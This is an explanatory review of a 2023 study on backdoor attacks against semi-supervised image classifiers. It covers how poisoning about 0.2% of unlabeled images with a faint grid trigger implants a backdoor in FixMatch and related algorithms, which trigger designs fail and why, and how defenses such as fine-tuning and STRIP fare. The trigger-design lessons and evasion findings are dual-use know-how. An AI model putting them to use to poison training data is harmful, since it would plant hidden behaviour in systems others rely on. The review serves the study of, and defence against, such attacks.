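# Backdoor attacks on semi-supervised learning: the 2023 study by Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr

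## How models learn from unlabeled data, and what the attacker is assumed to control

In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Lingjuan Lyu of Sony AI study attacks on image classifiers. They posted a preprint in November 2022 and published the final version at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2023. They showed that an attacker can make the trained model respond to a hidden pattern by tampering with about 0.2% of the training data, all of it unlabeled images. In most of their tests, adding the pattern to an image made the model give the attacker's chosen answer more than 80% of the time.

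An image classifier learns to sort pictures into classes. In ordinary supervised training, a person labels every picture, which is expensive, especially when only an expert such as a doctor can do it. Semi-supervised learning costs less because it trains the classifier on a small labeled set and a large unlabeled set, whose pictures nobody has to study. Carlini (2021) pointed out in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that paying people to review every unlabeled picture defeats the purpose of using unlabeled data, so an attacker can expect little scrutiny of it.

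### One training step of FixMatch

Shejwalkar and colleagues use FixMatch to explain their attack. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues at Google Research introduced this algorithm in *FixMatch* (2020). Its standard test is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, such as ship and horse, with 50,000 used for training. FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with labels on only 250 of the training images, and 88.61% with 40 labels, four per class.

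At each step, the training program takes 64 labeled images and 448 unlabeled ones. It computes an ordinary supervised loss on the labeled images, a number that falls as the model puts more probability on the correct class. For each unlabeled image, the program makes a lightly distorted copy, shifting the picture by up to an eighth of its size and, half the time, flipping it left to right. The model predicts a probability for every class from this copy. If one class gets a probability of at least 0.95, the program uses it as the image's pseudo-label, a label that the model assigns and then learns from. Otherwise, the program ignores the image at this step.

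The program then makes a second copy of the same image with strong augmentation: heavy random distortion, such as shifting the colors and masking a patch. It adjusts the model so that the prediction on this mangled copy moves toward the pseudo-label. The loss on the unlabeled images is

$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\; H\big(\hat{q}_b,\; p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

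where

- $B$ is the number of labeled images in the batch (64) and $\mu$ the ratio of unlabeled to labeled images (7), so the sum runs over 448 unlabeled images $u_b$;
- $p_m(y \mid \cdot)$ is the model's predicted probability distribution over the classes $y$ for a given image;
- $q_b$ is that distribution for the lightly distorted copy of $u_b$, and $\max(q_b)$ its largest entry;
- $\tau$ is the confidence threshold (0.95), and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise;
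- $\hat{q}_b$ is the pseudo-label, written as a distribution with all its probability on the winning class;
- $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$ is the strongly augmented copy;
- $H$ is cross-entropy, which here comes down to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the pseudo-label's class.

Suppose the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.97 on the lightly altered copy and 0.40 on the heavily altered one. The image passes the threshold and adds $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$ to the sum, and the update pushes the 0.40 upward. If the first probability were 0.80, the image would miss the threshold and add zero. The complete training loss is $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, where $\ell_s$ is the supervised loss and the weight $\lambda_u$ is 1.

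The unlabeled loss $\ell_u$ does not compare pseudo-labels with true labels. The labeled images help keep training accurate, mostly because the model learns chiefly from them early on, when few predictions reach the 0.95 threshold. As the model grows more confident, more unlabeled images pass the threshold and contribute to training. Confident wrong pseudo-labels are then treated the same as confident correct ones, and any odd feature in a correctly pseudo-labeled image also enters training.

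Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked FixMatch and four related algorithms, which differ mainly in how they make and use the model's predictions. *MixMatch* (2019) averages the predictions on several lightly distorted copies of an image, sharpens the average toward the most likely class, blends training examples together, and applies a squared-error loss to the unlabeled ones. *ReMixMatch* (2019) adds strongly augmented copies, trains the model to give them the same prediction as a lightly augmented copy, and rescales the predictions so that their overall class proportions match those of the labeled set. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) introduced UDA, which uses a confidence threshold and strong augmentation like FixMatch but trains toward a sharpened probability distribution instead of a single class. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues,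 2021) replaces the fixed threshold with one per class, which is lower for classes in which few unlabeled images have yet received confident predictions.

### Backdoors, dirty labels and clean labels

A backdoor is a learned behavior that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, which is an added pattern. Let $x$ be an image of true class $y^*$, $T$ the trigger, and $y^t$ the target class, which the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images. A backdoored model classifies $x + T$ as $y^t$ but still classifies $x$ as $y^*$. Classifying plain images correctly helps hide the backdoor, because a victim who tests the model on them will see normal accuracy.

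Poisoning, meaning altering or adding training examples, is one way to implant such a behavior. In dirty-label poisoning the attacker takes images from other classes, adds the trigger and changes their labels to the target class. A ship with the trigger on it goes into the training set as a "horse". The model then has an easy way to reduce its loss, since the trigger predicts the false label far more simply than anything about the ship does. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who checks labels can spot a ship filed under horses. Clean-label poisoning uses only examples that truly belong to the target class: the attacker puts the trigger on real horses, and the label "horse" stays correct. (In the preprint, Shejwalkar and colleagues define the term more widely, to cover any attack that alters images and leaves their labels alone. Their own attack is of the narrower kind.)

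Unlabeled data has no labels to falsify, so the distinction between clean-label and dirty-label attacks depends on the true class of the poisoned image. Shejwalkar and colleagues count an attack as dirty-label if it puts the trigger on unlabeled images from classes other than the target class and relies on the model to mislabel them. Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, call the same attacks "label-inconsistent", which is perhaps the better name because the attacker never assigns a label.

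### The threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Here the victim gathers training data from several sources, some of them untrusted, and trains a classifier by semi-supervised learning. The attacker wants the model to assign every triggered test image from outside the target class to the target class, and to behave normally otherwise. Shejwalkar and colleagues measure the first aim by the attack success rate, the share of those images that the model assigns to the target class, and the second by clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger.

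Shejwalkar and colleagues assume an attacker who can only contribute unlabeled training data. They rule out changes to the model's parameters or training code, which would require privileged access to the victim's systems. They also rule out poisoning the labeled data, reasoning that trainers inspect that small set closely but need not inspect the unlabeled set at all. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the attacker controls only 100 images in CIFAR-10 or its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100, 150 in SVHN (a set of house-number digits), and 200 in STL-10 (a benchmark designed for semi-supervised learning).

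"Not at all" may overstate how careless trainers are. Carlini notes that discarding obviously wrong images costs much less than labeling. For example, someone who could not diagnose a medical scan could still remove images that are not scans. This review would catch crudely poisoned images, but it would be less likely to catch a faint pattern on a genuine image of the right kind.

The paper gives two accounts of what the attacker knows. In the abstract, Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attacker with "no knowledge" of the victim's training pipeline, and in the introduction they say this includes the training algorithm. Yet their threat model assumes that the attacker knows the details of the semi-supervised algorithm and lacks only the model's architecture and the training data. The experiments make some use of this knowledge. Shejwalkar and colleagues used the same type of trigger against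 all five algorithms but varied its brightness. On CIFAR-10 it was 20 on the usual 255-step pixel scale for FixMatch, UDA and FlexMatch, and 30 for MixMatch and ReMixMatch. An attacker who did not know the algorithm would have to choose one value in advance. They do not report how much this would reduce the attack's success, though the fact that one type of trigger worked against all five suggests that the attack's dependence on the algorithm is limited.

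The second, deeper difficulty is where the attacker gets images. The threat model assumes that the attacker knows the classification task but has no data from the true distribution, meaning no images of the kind the victim trains on. But the clean-label attack begins by selecting images from the target class.

The poisoned images in the experiments appear to be the benchmarks' own training images with the trigger added. Shejwalkar and colleagues name no outside source, and they describe the attack as adding a trigger to "a subset of target class data". For a variant that they tried and dropped, they started from randomly selected unlabeled samples of the target class. In an experiment with FixMatch on CIFAR-10, they used 100 of the 50,000 training images as labeled data and poisoned 100. Their plot of training losses gives the number of unpoisoned images as the remaining 49,800, as expected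 if the poisoned images were taken from the training set.

STL-10's 100,000 unlabeled images have no class labels, as Zhang and colleagues note, so someone had to either take the 200 target-class images from the labeled portion or pick them out of the unlabeled images, and Shejwalkar and colleagues do not say which.

The attack is still realistic, since anyone can find photographs of classes like "horse" or "truck" online. But the reported success rates were achieved with images that matched the victim's data perfectly in subject, framing and resolution, which gives the attacker more than the stated threat model allows. The paper does not establish how much less successful the attack would be with photographs from another source. For specialized material, such as medical scans, an attacker might struggle even to obtain suitable target-class images.

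Feng and colleagues state the same need more explicitly. The attacker they call "zero-knowledge" does not know the algorithm, the architecture or the complete training set, but it does know the distribution of the victim's data. It also prepares a stand-in dataset that contains images of the target class. This attacker knows less about the training method than the one in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* but more about the data, at least under the stated assumptions.

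### Earlier attacks on unlabeled data

Two attacks from 2021 had already shown that unlabeled data could carry poison. Carlini set out to misclassify one image chosen in advance and explicitly left backdoors aside. The attacker picks a victim image $x^*$ and a wrong label for it, then finds a labeled training image $x'$ that really has that label. Between the two the attacker lays a path of blended pictures,

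$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x^*, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

and slips them into the unlabeled set, packing them about three times as densely near $x'$ as near $x^*$. The model learns the correct label of $x'$ early, since that image is in the labeled set. It then gives the same label to the nearest blend, which looks almost identical, trains on that guess, extends it to the next blend, and so on until the label reaches $x^*$. In the run that Carlini traced, the wrong label arrived at the final image around the 80th pass through the data.

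Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabeled set succeeded in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch on CIFAR-10, and in 67% of attempts averaged over three algorithms and three datasets. These figures assume the attacker knows at least one labeled example. Without one, Carlini had to add more supporting paths and raise the poisoning rate to between 0.5% and 1%, and even at the higher rate only about half of the attempts produced the intended label. The attack also affects only the chosen image, so the attacker needs a second path to misclassify a second image.

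In *DeHiB*, short for "deep hidden backdoor", Yan, Li and colleagues (2021) pursued the wider goal by placing malicious images in the unlabeled set so that the trained model would respond to a trigger. The attack takes images from both the target class and other classes and adds an adversarial perturbation, a small calculated change to the pixels that leads a classifier to predict the target class. It then adds the trigger. If the perturbation also works on the victim's model, that model assigns the target class as the pseudo-label and learns to associate the trigger with that class.

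To calculate the perturbation, the attacker needs a classifier that resembles the victim's. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that DeHiB trains one on the victim's labeled data. They consider that access unrealistic and found that the attack almost never worked without it. Feng and colleagues object to another assumption, that the victim first trains a model on the labeled examples and only then adds the unlabeled ones. Most leading algorithms, including FixMatch, train on both from the start. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite two other backdoor studies that also assume access to the labeled data. Their own contribution is therefore to combine a backdoor that works on arbitrary inputs with an attacker who never sees a labeled example.

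In December 2022, a month after the preprint, *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) also examined backdoors introduced through unlabeled samples, with the same assumption that the attacker has no control over the training labels. Its analysis also focuses on which pseudo-labels the poisoned samples are likely to receive, and it found two simple attacks consistently effective when the trigger could survive augmentation.

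## How poisoned unlabeled images implant a backdoor

The attacker takes genuine images of the target class, adds the same faint pattern to each, and puts them in the unlabeled set. Shejwalkar and colleagues use three images to explain why this works. Suppose the target class is "horse" and the attacker adds the trigger $T$ to three photographs of horses, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Early in training, the model has learned mostly from the labeled images, none of which contains $T$, so it classifies the three pictures by their content and, if it recognizes them, gives each the pseudo-label "horse". It then trains on $x_1+T$, $x_2+T$ and $x_3+T$ under that label. The horses differ in pose, color and background, while $T$ is the same in all three pictures. Detecting $T$ is easier than recognizing a horse, so the model learns to associate $T$ with "horse". If that association becomes strong enough,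 the model also classifies a ship with $T$ on it as a horse.

A simplified calculation shows what this last step depends on. Suppose the model's score for the target class is the sum of a part that comes from the picture's content and an amount $v$ that counts only when the trigger is visible. Over a stretch of training, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes $v$ by roughly

$$\Delta v = \eta \sum_{i} t_i\,\big(\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y^t) - p_i\big)$$

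where

- the sum runs over the poisoned images that pass the confidence threshold, and $\eta$ is the step size;
- $t_i$ is 1 if the trigger is still visible after strong augmentation and 0 if it is not;
- $\hat{y}_i$ is the image's pseudo-label and $y^t$ the target class;
- $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives the target class on the strongly augmented copy.

For ten poisoned horse images with a visible trigger and $p_i = 0.6$, the sum is $10 \times 0.4 = 4$ if all ten are labeled "horse". If three have other labels, the sum falls to $7 \times 0.4 - 3 \times 0.6 = 1$. If all ten have the right label but the model already gives "horse" a probability of 0.98, the sum is only 0.2, because there is little error left for the trigger to remove. Unpoisoned images do not enter the sum, so even a very large number of them does not directly push $v$ back down. The example simplifies how a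 real network adds up evidence, but it helps explain many of the results below.

The length of training also matters. With FixMatch's standard batch of 448 unlabeled images, each step on CIFAR-10 includes on average about one of the 100 poisoned images. But over the 200,000 steps of the main experiments, each poisoned image appears about 1,800 times.

Shejwalkar and colleagues checked the order of events on CIFAR-10, with "horse" (class 7) as the target. For FixMatch, they plotted the average pseudo-label of the poisoned images during training. The average moved toward 7, and the attack success rate rose some time later. For ReMixMatch, they plotted the model's confidence that the poisoned images were horses. This confidence began low, probably because ReMixMatch adjusts its predictions to match the expected class proportions. It later became very high, and the model then learned the trigger.

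The FixMatch measure is crude because an equal mixture of frogs (class 6) and ships (class 8) also averages 7. The ReMixMatch curve does not have this problem. Both curves fit the explanation, but they cannot show that the correct labels cause the backdoor. Attacks in which one step goes wrong are more informative about the cause.

### Three lessons from attacks that failed

Shejwalkar and colleagues first tried four existing attacks against the five algorithms on CIFAR-10, poisoning 100 images each time. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the algorithms.

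| Attack | Source of the poisoned images | What the attacker adds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeHiB, with the victim's labeled data | Target class and other classes | Adversarial perturbation and a fixed pattern | 10.9–35.8% |
| DeHiB, without that data | Target class and other classes | Adversarial perturbation and a fixed pattern | 0.9–1.2% |
| Clean-label BadNets | Target class | Small bright squares | 0–10.2% |
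| Label-consistent attack | Target class | Adversarial perturbation and a pattern | 0–1.1% |
| Narcissus | Target class | Adversarial perturbation the size of the image | 0–2.2% |

DeHiB fails because the poisoned images get the wrong pseudo-labels. It makes small calculated changes to images from other classes so that the model classifies them as the target class, but these changes stop working when training distorts the images. *Supplementary material for The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, 2023) gives an example in which the model classifies an airplane, a car and a bird as horses. After random cropping, it labels the airplane a ship and the other two cats. The trigger then appears under several labels, which pull $v$ in different directions. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that dirty-label attacks with a fixed trigger all failed for the same reason.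 Their first lesson is that an attacker should poison images that really belong to the target class.

Clean-label BadNets follows that lesson, and its horse images keep the label "horse" even after cropping. But strong augmentation often removes or covers the small squares, so $t_i$ is 0. A test with ordinary supervised learning supports this account. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 83.4% of the time without strong augmentation and 0.0% with it. The poisoned images had correct labels in both cases, so the labels cannot explain the difference. The second lesson is that the trigger should cover the whole image, so that every distorted copy still contains much of it.

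Narcissus meets both of these conditions. It computes a perturbation that makes a classifier more confident in the target class and spreads it over the whole image. The attack still fails, and Shejwalkar and colleagues give two reasons. First, the perturbation is sensitive to noise, so even light distortion stops the model from giving the images the right pseudo-label. In their example, the model labels three poisoned horses as a deer, a cat and a bird. Second, the pattern does not repeat, so cropping removes parts of it that appear nowhere else in the image. The third lesson is therefore that the trigger should resist noise and repeat, so that any part left after cropping can still act as the trigger.

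The evidence for noise resistance is stronger than the evidence for repetition. In supervised learning, where the poisoned images came with correct labels, Narcissus succeeded 99.5% of the time under strong augmentation. Its pattern can evidently survive heavy distortion, which suggests that it failed in semi-supervised learning mainly because of wrong pseudo-labels. To test repetition more directly, Shejwalkar and colleagues tried other image-sized patterns on target-class images, including a ramp, a sinusoidal pattern and a circular one. These failed. The paper presents them as non-repeating, but a caption in the supplement describes the ramp and the sinusoidal pattern as "somewhat repetitive". If so, some repetition was not enough, and the test does not show how much a trigger needs.

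Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr use a faint, regular grid that covers the whole image as their trigger. The grid is identical in every poisoned image, and all its parts look much alike. On CIFAR-10 it changes no pixel by more than 30 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with 32 for DeHiB and Narcissus and 255 for the bright squares. The researchers describe the three lessons as minimum constraints, which might change with other algorithms or threat models.

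Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr abandoned two variants that test the explanation further. In one, they combined the grid with the Narcissus perturbation, hoping that the model would label the poisoned images more confidently. The grid had worked alone, but the combined attack failed because the images no longer received the target class as their pseudo-label.

The other variant adapted Carlini's paths of blended pictures. For each of ten target-class images $s$, the attacker made ten blends between $s$ and $s+T$, using a brighter trigger than usual:

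$$\beta s + (1-\beta)(s+T) = s + (1-\beta)\,T, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

Each blend is therefore the same image with a weaker trigger. The model labeled all 100 correctly, yet the attack's success rate was low. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that many of the blends did not help the model learn the trigger, which left far fewer effective poisoned images. On this evidence, the attack needs correct labels, but they are not enough for it to succeed.

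### How difficult the poisoned images should be

If the backdoor depends on correct pseudo-labels, the attack should do worse on classes that the model recognizes poorly. Shejwalkar and colleagues mostly found this when they varied the target class. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was only 72% on birds and 65% on cats, and the attack was less successful for both. They saw the same pattern for cats and dogs with ReMixMatch, and for the digits 3 and 5 in SVHN with FixMatch.

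Frogs and ships did not fit, because FixMatch recognized them well but the attack succeeded only about 65% of the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that these classes are so easy to learn that the trigger does not help the model. This is plausible, since the trigger can add little when $p_i$ is already high. But if the attack can fail because a class is either too hard or too easy to learn, the explanation can fit almost any result unless someone measures difficulty separately. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) also found large differences between target classes but did not establish the cause.

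Wang and colleagues trained two models on CIFAR-10 with the same 100 poisoned images, one from scratch and the other starting from parameters already trained on clean pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The pre-trained model was much less vulnerable, especially in the first 100,000 steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the trigger competes with the real content of the images early in training, and that a model that has already learned useful features is harder to mislead. So a model that recognizes the target class well gives the poisoned images the right label, but it also has less to gain from the trigger.

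In *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Marissa Connor and Vincent Emanuele attacked FixMatch at a poisoning rate of 1% and perturbed the poisoned images to different degrees to make them more confusing to the model. Moderate perturbation worked best, with an average success rate of 93.6% at one setting, while strong perturbation made the attack fail. *Exploring Vulnerabilities of Semi-Supervised Learning to Simple Backdoor Attacks* (2023), a workshop version of the work, reports a highest average of 96.9%.

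The simplified calculation predicts such a peak. The trigger has little error to remove when the images are too easy, and images that are too confusing get the wrong labels. This makes the suggestion about frogs and ships more credible, although it does not show that those classes were too easy.

Connor and Emanuele also found that the backdoor forms suddenly, at a tipping point in training. A feedback loop would explain this. The lightly distorted copy from which the model derives the pseudo-label also contains the trigger. Once the model treats the trigger as even slight evidence for the target class, its confidence on some poisoned images it was unsure about can rise above the threshold. The model then trains on those images too, which makes it rely more on the trigger.

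### How many poisoned images and how many labels

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 0.5% and got the best results between 0.2% and 0.4%, where the attack's success rate stayed above 60%. Below this range, almost all the poisoned images got the right label, but there were too few. Above it, they write, some of the images got arbitrary labels, so the same trigger appeared under several classes and the model ignored it.

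The second half of this explanation is less convincing. Mixed labels would weaken the attack, but Shejwalkar and colleagues present no measurements of the pseudo-labels at the higher rates. It is also not obvious why adding more poisoned horse images should make each one harder to recognize. To save computing time, they shortened these runs to 50,000 steps for FixMatch and 100,000 for ReMixMatch, and longer runs might have given a different result.

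Connor and Emanuele's attacks, by contrast, failed below a poisoning rate of 0.6%. Above that rate, their success increased and then leveled off, with no decline up to 5%, the highest rate tested. The upper limit of 0.4% may therefore apply only to the grid trigger or to the shorter runs. In both studies, an attack could fail because too few images were poisoned, but the number required differed considerably.

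Shejwalkar and colleagues tried using several copies of each poisoned image while keeping the overall poisoning rate at 0.2%. Against FlexMatch on CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's success rate slightly, from 87.9% to 89.1%. They did not adopt the method because the benefit depended on choosing the right number of copies.

Varying the number of labeled images is a weaker test of the explanation. More labels should improve the pseudo-labels and so help the attack, at least until the images become too easy. Shejwalkar and colleagues used between 50 and 500 labels in most of these tests and found success rates above 70% in almost every case. As they added labels, the success rate fell and then rose on CIFAR-10, but rose and then fell on SVHN. They don't say why the datasets differ, and the explanation as it stands does not predict the difference.

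ReMixMatch was less vulnerable than FixMatch in the CIFAR-10 runs, even though it recognized the target class about as well. Shejwalkar and colleagues' better explanation is that ReMixMatch blends pairs of training images and their labels, which makes the trigger fainter. When Wang and colleagues added a similar blending step to FixMatch, the attack's success rate dropped from 93.8% to 26.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.8% to 53.8% on CIFAR-100. They argue that blending spreads the trigger across many classes and so stops it from being linked to a single class. But their method also gives the clean labeled image at least half the weight in each blend, which makes the trigger fainter, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

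### Whether the trigger must cover the whole image

Connor and Emanuele's results directly challenge the second lesson. Their trigger occupied only the four corners of the image and succeeded 90.0% of the time. A single 8-by-8-pixel patch, which would cover only about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, succeeded 94.5% of the time, but a single 4-by-4-pixel patch succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Taken literally, the rule that a trigger must span the image is wrong, and the larger patch's success also counts against the rule that the pattern must repeat.

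The reasoning behind the rule is sounder, because the attack depends on enough of the trigger surviving augmentation. In *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, Lee, Kao and colleagues (2024) calculated how likely a randomly placed mask is to disable a single trigger, and found that a trigger in a corner is the least likely to be disabled. Their model keeps the mask fully inside the image, so a mask 16 pixels wide has $17 \times 17 = 289$ possible positions in an image 32 pixels wide. It completely covers a 4-by-4 patch in the center from 169 of them, but covers the same patch in a corner from only one. A mask of this size also cannot touch small patches in two corners at once, so if there is a patch in each corner, at least three remain intact.

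If the single 4-by-4 patch was in a corner, masking would therefore not explain its failure, but shifting might. FixMatch's light distortion can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to four pixels, enough to push such a patch out of the frame. The same shift would leave at least one of four small corner patches in the frame, and at least a quarter of an 8-by-8 patch. The larger patches may also work better because they give the model a stronger signal.

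Different poisoning rates largely explain the two studies' different results. Connor and Emanuele used a poisoning rate five times that of Shejwalkar and colleagues, and found that their attacks failed below 0.6%. At 0.2%, the small squares of clean-label BadNets also did poorly, with a success rate of at most 15.3% on CIFAR-10 even in a second set of runs, whereas the image-sized grid worked. A trigger that covers the whole image therefore seems to require fewer poisoned images, but a smaller one can probably work if the attacker supplies more of them. Connor and Emanuele also perturbed their images, however, which may account for part of their success with small triggers.

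## Which algorithms were vulnerable, and which defenses worked

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their grid trigger on 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset: all five algorithms on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, and three of them on CIFAR-100. They wrote of twenty combinations in the preprint's abstract, but they left out UDA and FlexMatch on CIFAR-100 because one FixMatch run there took six days. They used the 0.2% poisoning rate except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where they poisoned only 50 images. They reported the median of five runs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the median of three for STL-10, and a single run for CIFAR-100.

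On CIFAR-10, MixMatch used 4,000 labeled images and the other algorithms used 100, so its results are not directly comparable with theirs.

Lee and colleagues later repeated all 18 combinations, averaging three runs of each, before testing their own defense. Each cell below gives the original attack success rate in percent, followed by the retest rate.

| Dataset | MixMatch | ReMixMatch | UDA | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
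|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.8 / 98.1 | 84.3 / 83.7 | 81.5 / 98.1 | 88.1 / 97.5 | 87.9 / 97.2 |
| SVHN | 83.7 / 88.7 | 51.1 / 50.0 | 95.5 / 97.3 | 97.1 / 98.8 | 50.1 / 98.8 |
| STL-10 | 86.2 / 79.9 | 82.2 / 74.9 | 57.1 / 96.3 | 92.4 / 99.6 | 49.8 / 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.8 / 93.2 | 97.1 / 94.8 | not run | 91.8 / 99.2 | not run |

Fourteen of the 18 original attack success rates are above 80%. The other four are between 49.8% and 57.1%: ReMixMatch and FlexMatch on SVHN, and UDA and FlexMatch on STL-10. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention these exceptions in their introduction, but later incorrectly write that their success rates exceed 80% "in all the cases".

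In the retest, three of the four weak results rose above 96%. A brighter trigger may explain the change for FlexMatch on SVHN, since the original trigger had a brightness of 20 and Lee and colleagues report using 30. It does not explain the two STL-10 results, for which the original trigger was already at 30. The two teams used different code libraries, and the original FlexMatch models reached only 85.4% accuracy on SVHN even without an attack, compared with 93.9% on poisoned data in the retest. The low success rates therefore probably reflect those training runs more than any resistance in UDA or FlexMatch.

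The attack's success rate stayed near 50% in both studies only for ReMixMatch on SVHN. ReMixMatch blends training images, but this is probably not the whole reason, because MixMatch blends them too and the attack on it succeeded more than 80% of the time on the same data. The way ReMixMatch rescales its predictions may also have contributed. SVHN's labeled set has equal numbers of each digit and its unlabeled set does not, so rescaling could distort the pseudo-labels. Neither team tested this explanation.

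The attack depends heavily on correct pseudo-labels, so its success on CIFAR-100 is surprising. FixMatch correctly classified only about 49% of clean test images from the target class, yet the attack succeeded 91.8% of the time. This is probably because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so 100 poisoned images make up a fifth of the target class, compared with a fiftieth on CIFAR-10. Even if the model mislabels many of them, the trigger still appears in a large share of the images it learns that class from.

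Wang and colleagues also list success rates of 50.1% for FlexMatch on SVHN and 49.8% on STL-10. Both entries match the original study's results exactly, including the clean accuracy, and Wang and colleagues reused some of those results, so the entries are not independent confirmation. They add new results for FlexMatch on CIFAR-100, where the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time, and for a newer algorithm, SemiReward, where it succeeded 68.7% to 96.3% of the time, depending on the dataset.

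Ordinary supervised learning was vulnerable too. When Shejwalkar and colleagues put the grid on 0.2% of a fully labeled CIFAR-10 training set, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without strong augmentation and 88.9% with it. The success rate against FixMatch was almost the same as the second figure, at 88.1%, so in this case having no control over the labels barely reduced the attack's success.

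### Brightness and clean accuracy

Across the four datasets, the brightness of the original trigger ranged from 10 for FixMatch on CIFAR-100 to 40 for MixMatch and ReMixMatch on STL-10. Lee and colleagues' description suggests that they used 30 throughout their retest. If so, the retest shows how well the attack works when the attacker must use a single brightness. Fifteen of the 18 rates still exceeded 80%. The rates for MixMatch and ReMixMatch on STL-10, where 30 was dimmer than the original trigger, fell to 79.9% and 74.9%.

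The attack had little effect on clean accuracy. The largest drop was 1.5 percentage points, for FlexMatch on SVHN. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.5%. Ordinary variation between runs is a better explanation for this rise than the one Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest, that the trigger gives the model an extra signal for learning the target class. Accuracy on that class rose by only 0.1 points, and the class makes up a tenth of the test set, so this would add about 0.01 points to overall accuracy.

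### The five defenses tried first

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five existing defenses on four combinations. The table gives the attack success rate for four of the defenses, with clean accuracy in brackets. The fifth, STRIP, screens test inputs and leaves the model unchanged.

| Dataset and algorithm | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural attention distillation | Anti-backdoor learning |
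|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 88.1 (93.5) | 81.5 (92.9) | 82.6 (91.7) | 64.0 (88.4) | 89.3 (93.2) |
| CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | 84.3 (90.6) | 76.8 (90.7) | 81.8 (88.9) | 61.3 (87.1) | 86.1 (90.0) |
| SVHN, FixMatch | 97.1 (94.5) | 95.2 (93.4) | 98.1 (95.1) | 92.1 (82.3) | 97.1 (94.0) |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 83.7 (93.2) | 79.4 (92.1) | 80.8 (92.8) | 80.4 (84.3) | 84.1 (93.1) |

Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on clean labeled images to try to remove its response to the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues used the labeled images that the algorithm had already trained on, which numbered 100 for FixMatch on CIFAR-10. The model had probably fitted those images well already, and none of them contains the trigger, so training on them again probably does little to change how the model responds to it. They could reduce the attack's success rate further only by lowering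 clean accuracy so much that the model became unusable.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because a backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. When Shejwalkar and colleagues removed 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer for FixMatch on SVHN, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time. The backdoor evidently did not depend on a small group of neurons that are inactive on clean images.

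Neural attention distillation worked best of the five defenses. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the model to serve as a teacher, then trains the original so that its internal activations match the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, this cut the attack's success rate by 24.1 points (the paper's text gives 22.1) and clean accuracy by 5.1. It did little against the attack on SVHN, where fine-tuning had not produced a good teacher. Clean accuracy there fell by about 9 to 12 points.

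STRIP heavily distorts each incoming test image and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions should vary for a clean image but stay on the target class for one with a trigger. STRIP caught more than 90% of triggered images for FixMatch on SVHN, where the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time. It failed completely on the other three combinations of algorithm and dataset, where the attack succeeded between 80% and 90% of the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that STRIP works only if the backdoor is very firmly established. An attacker might therefore do better with a slightly less reliable backdoor.

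During training, anti-backdoor learning picks out examples whose loss falls unusually fast, on the assumption that a trigger is easy to learn, and then trains the model to do worse on them. In semi-supervised learning, strong augmentation keeps the loss on poisoned images about as high as the loss on clean ones. The defense therefore could not separate them, and the attack's success rate did not fall in any of the four combinations.

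### The conflict over fine-tuning

Fine-tuning worked much better for Lee and colleagues. For FixMatch on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 3.6% and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Across all 18 combinations, the success rate after fine-tuning never exceeded 9%. Wang and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning left the success rate for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 at 86.5%, close to the original 81.5%.

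The obvious explanation is that Lee and colleagues had more clean data, but they describe that data in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write that they gave fine-tuning and three other defenses "5% of the labeled data as extra clean data". If this means 5% of the full CIFAR-10 training set, that is 2,500 images, 25 times as many as in the original test. But in the *Supplementary Material for Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, they write that they fine-tuned on the algorithm's own labeled training data, which for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 was again 100 images.

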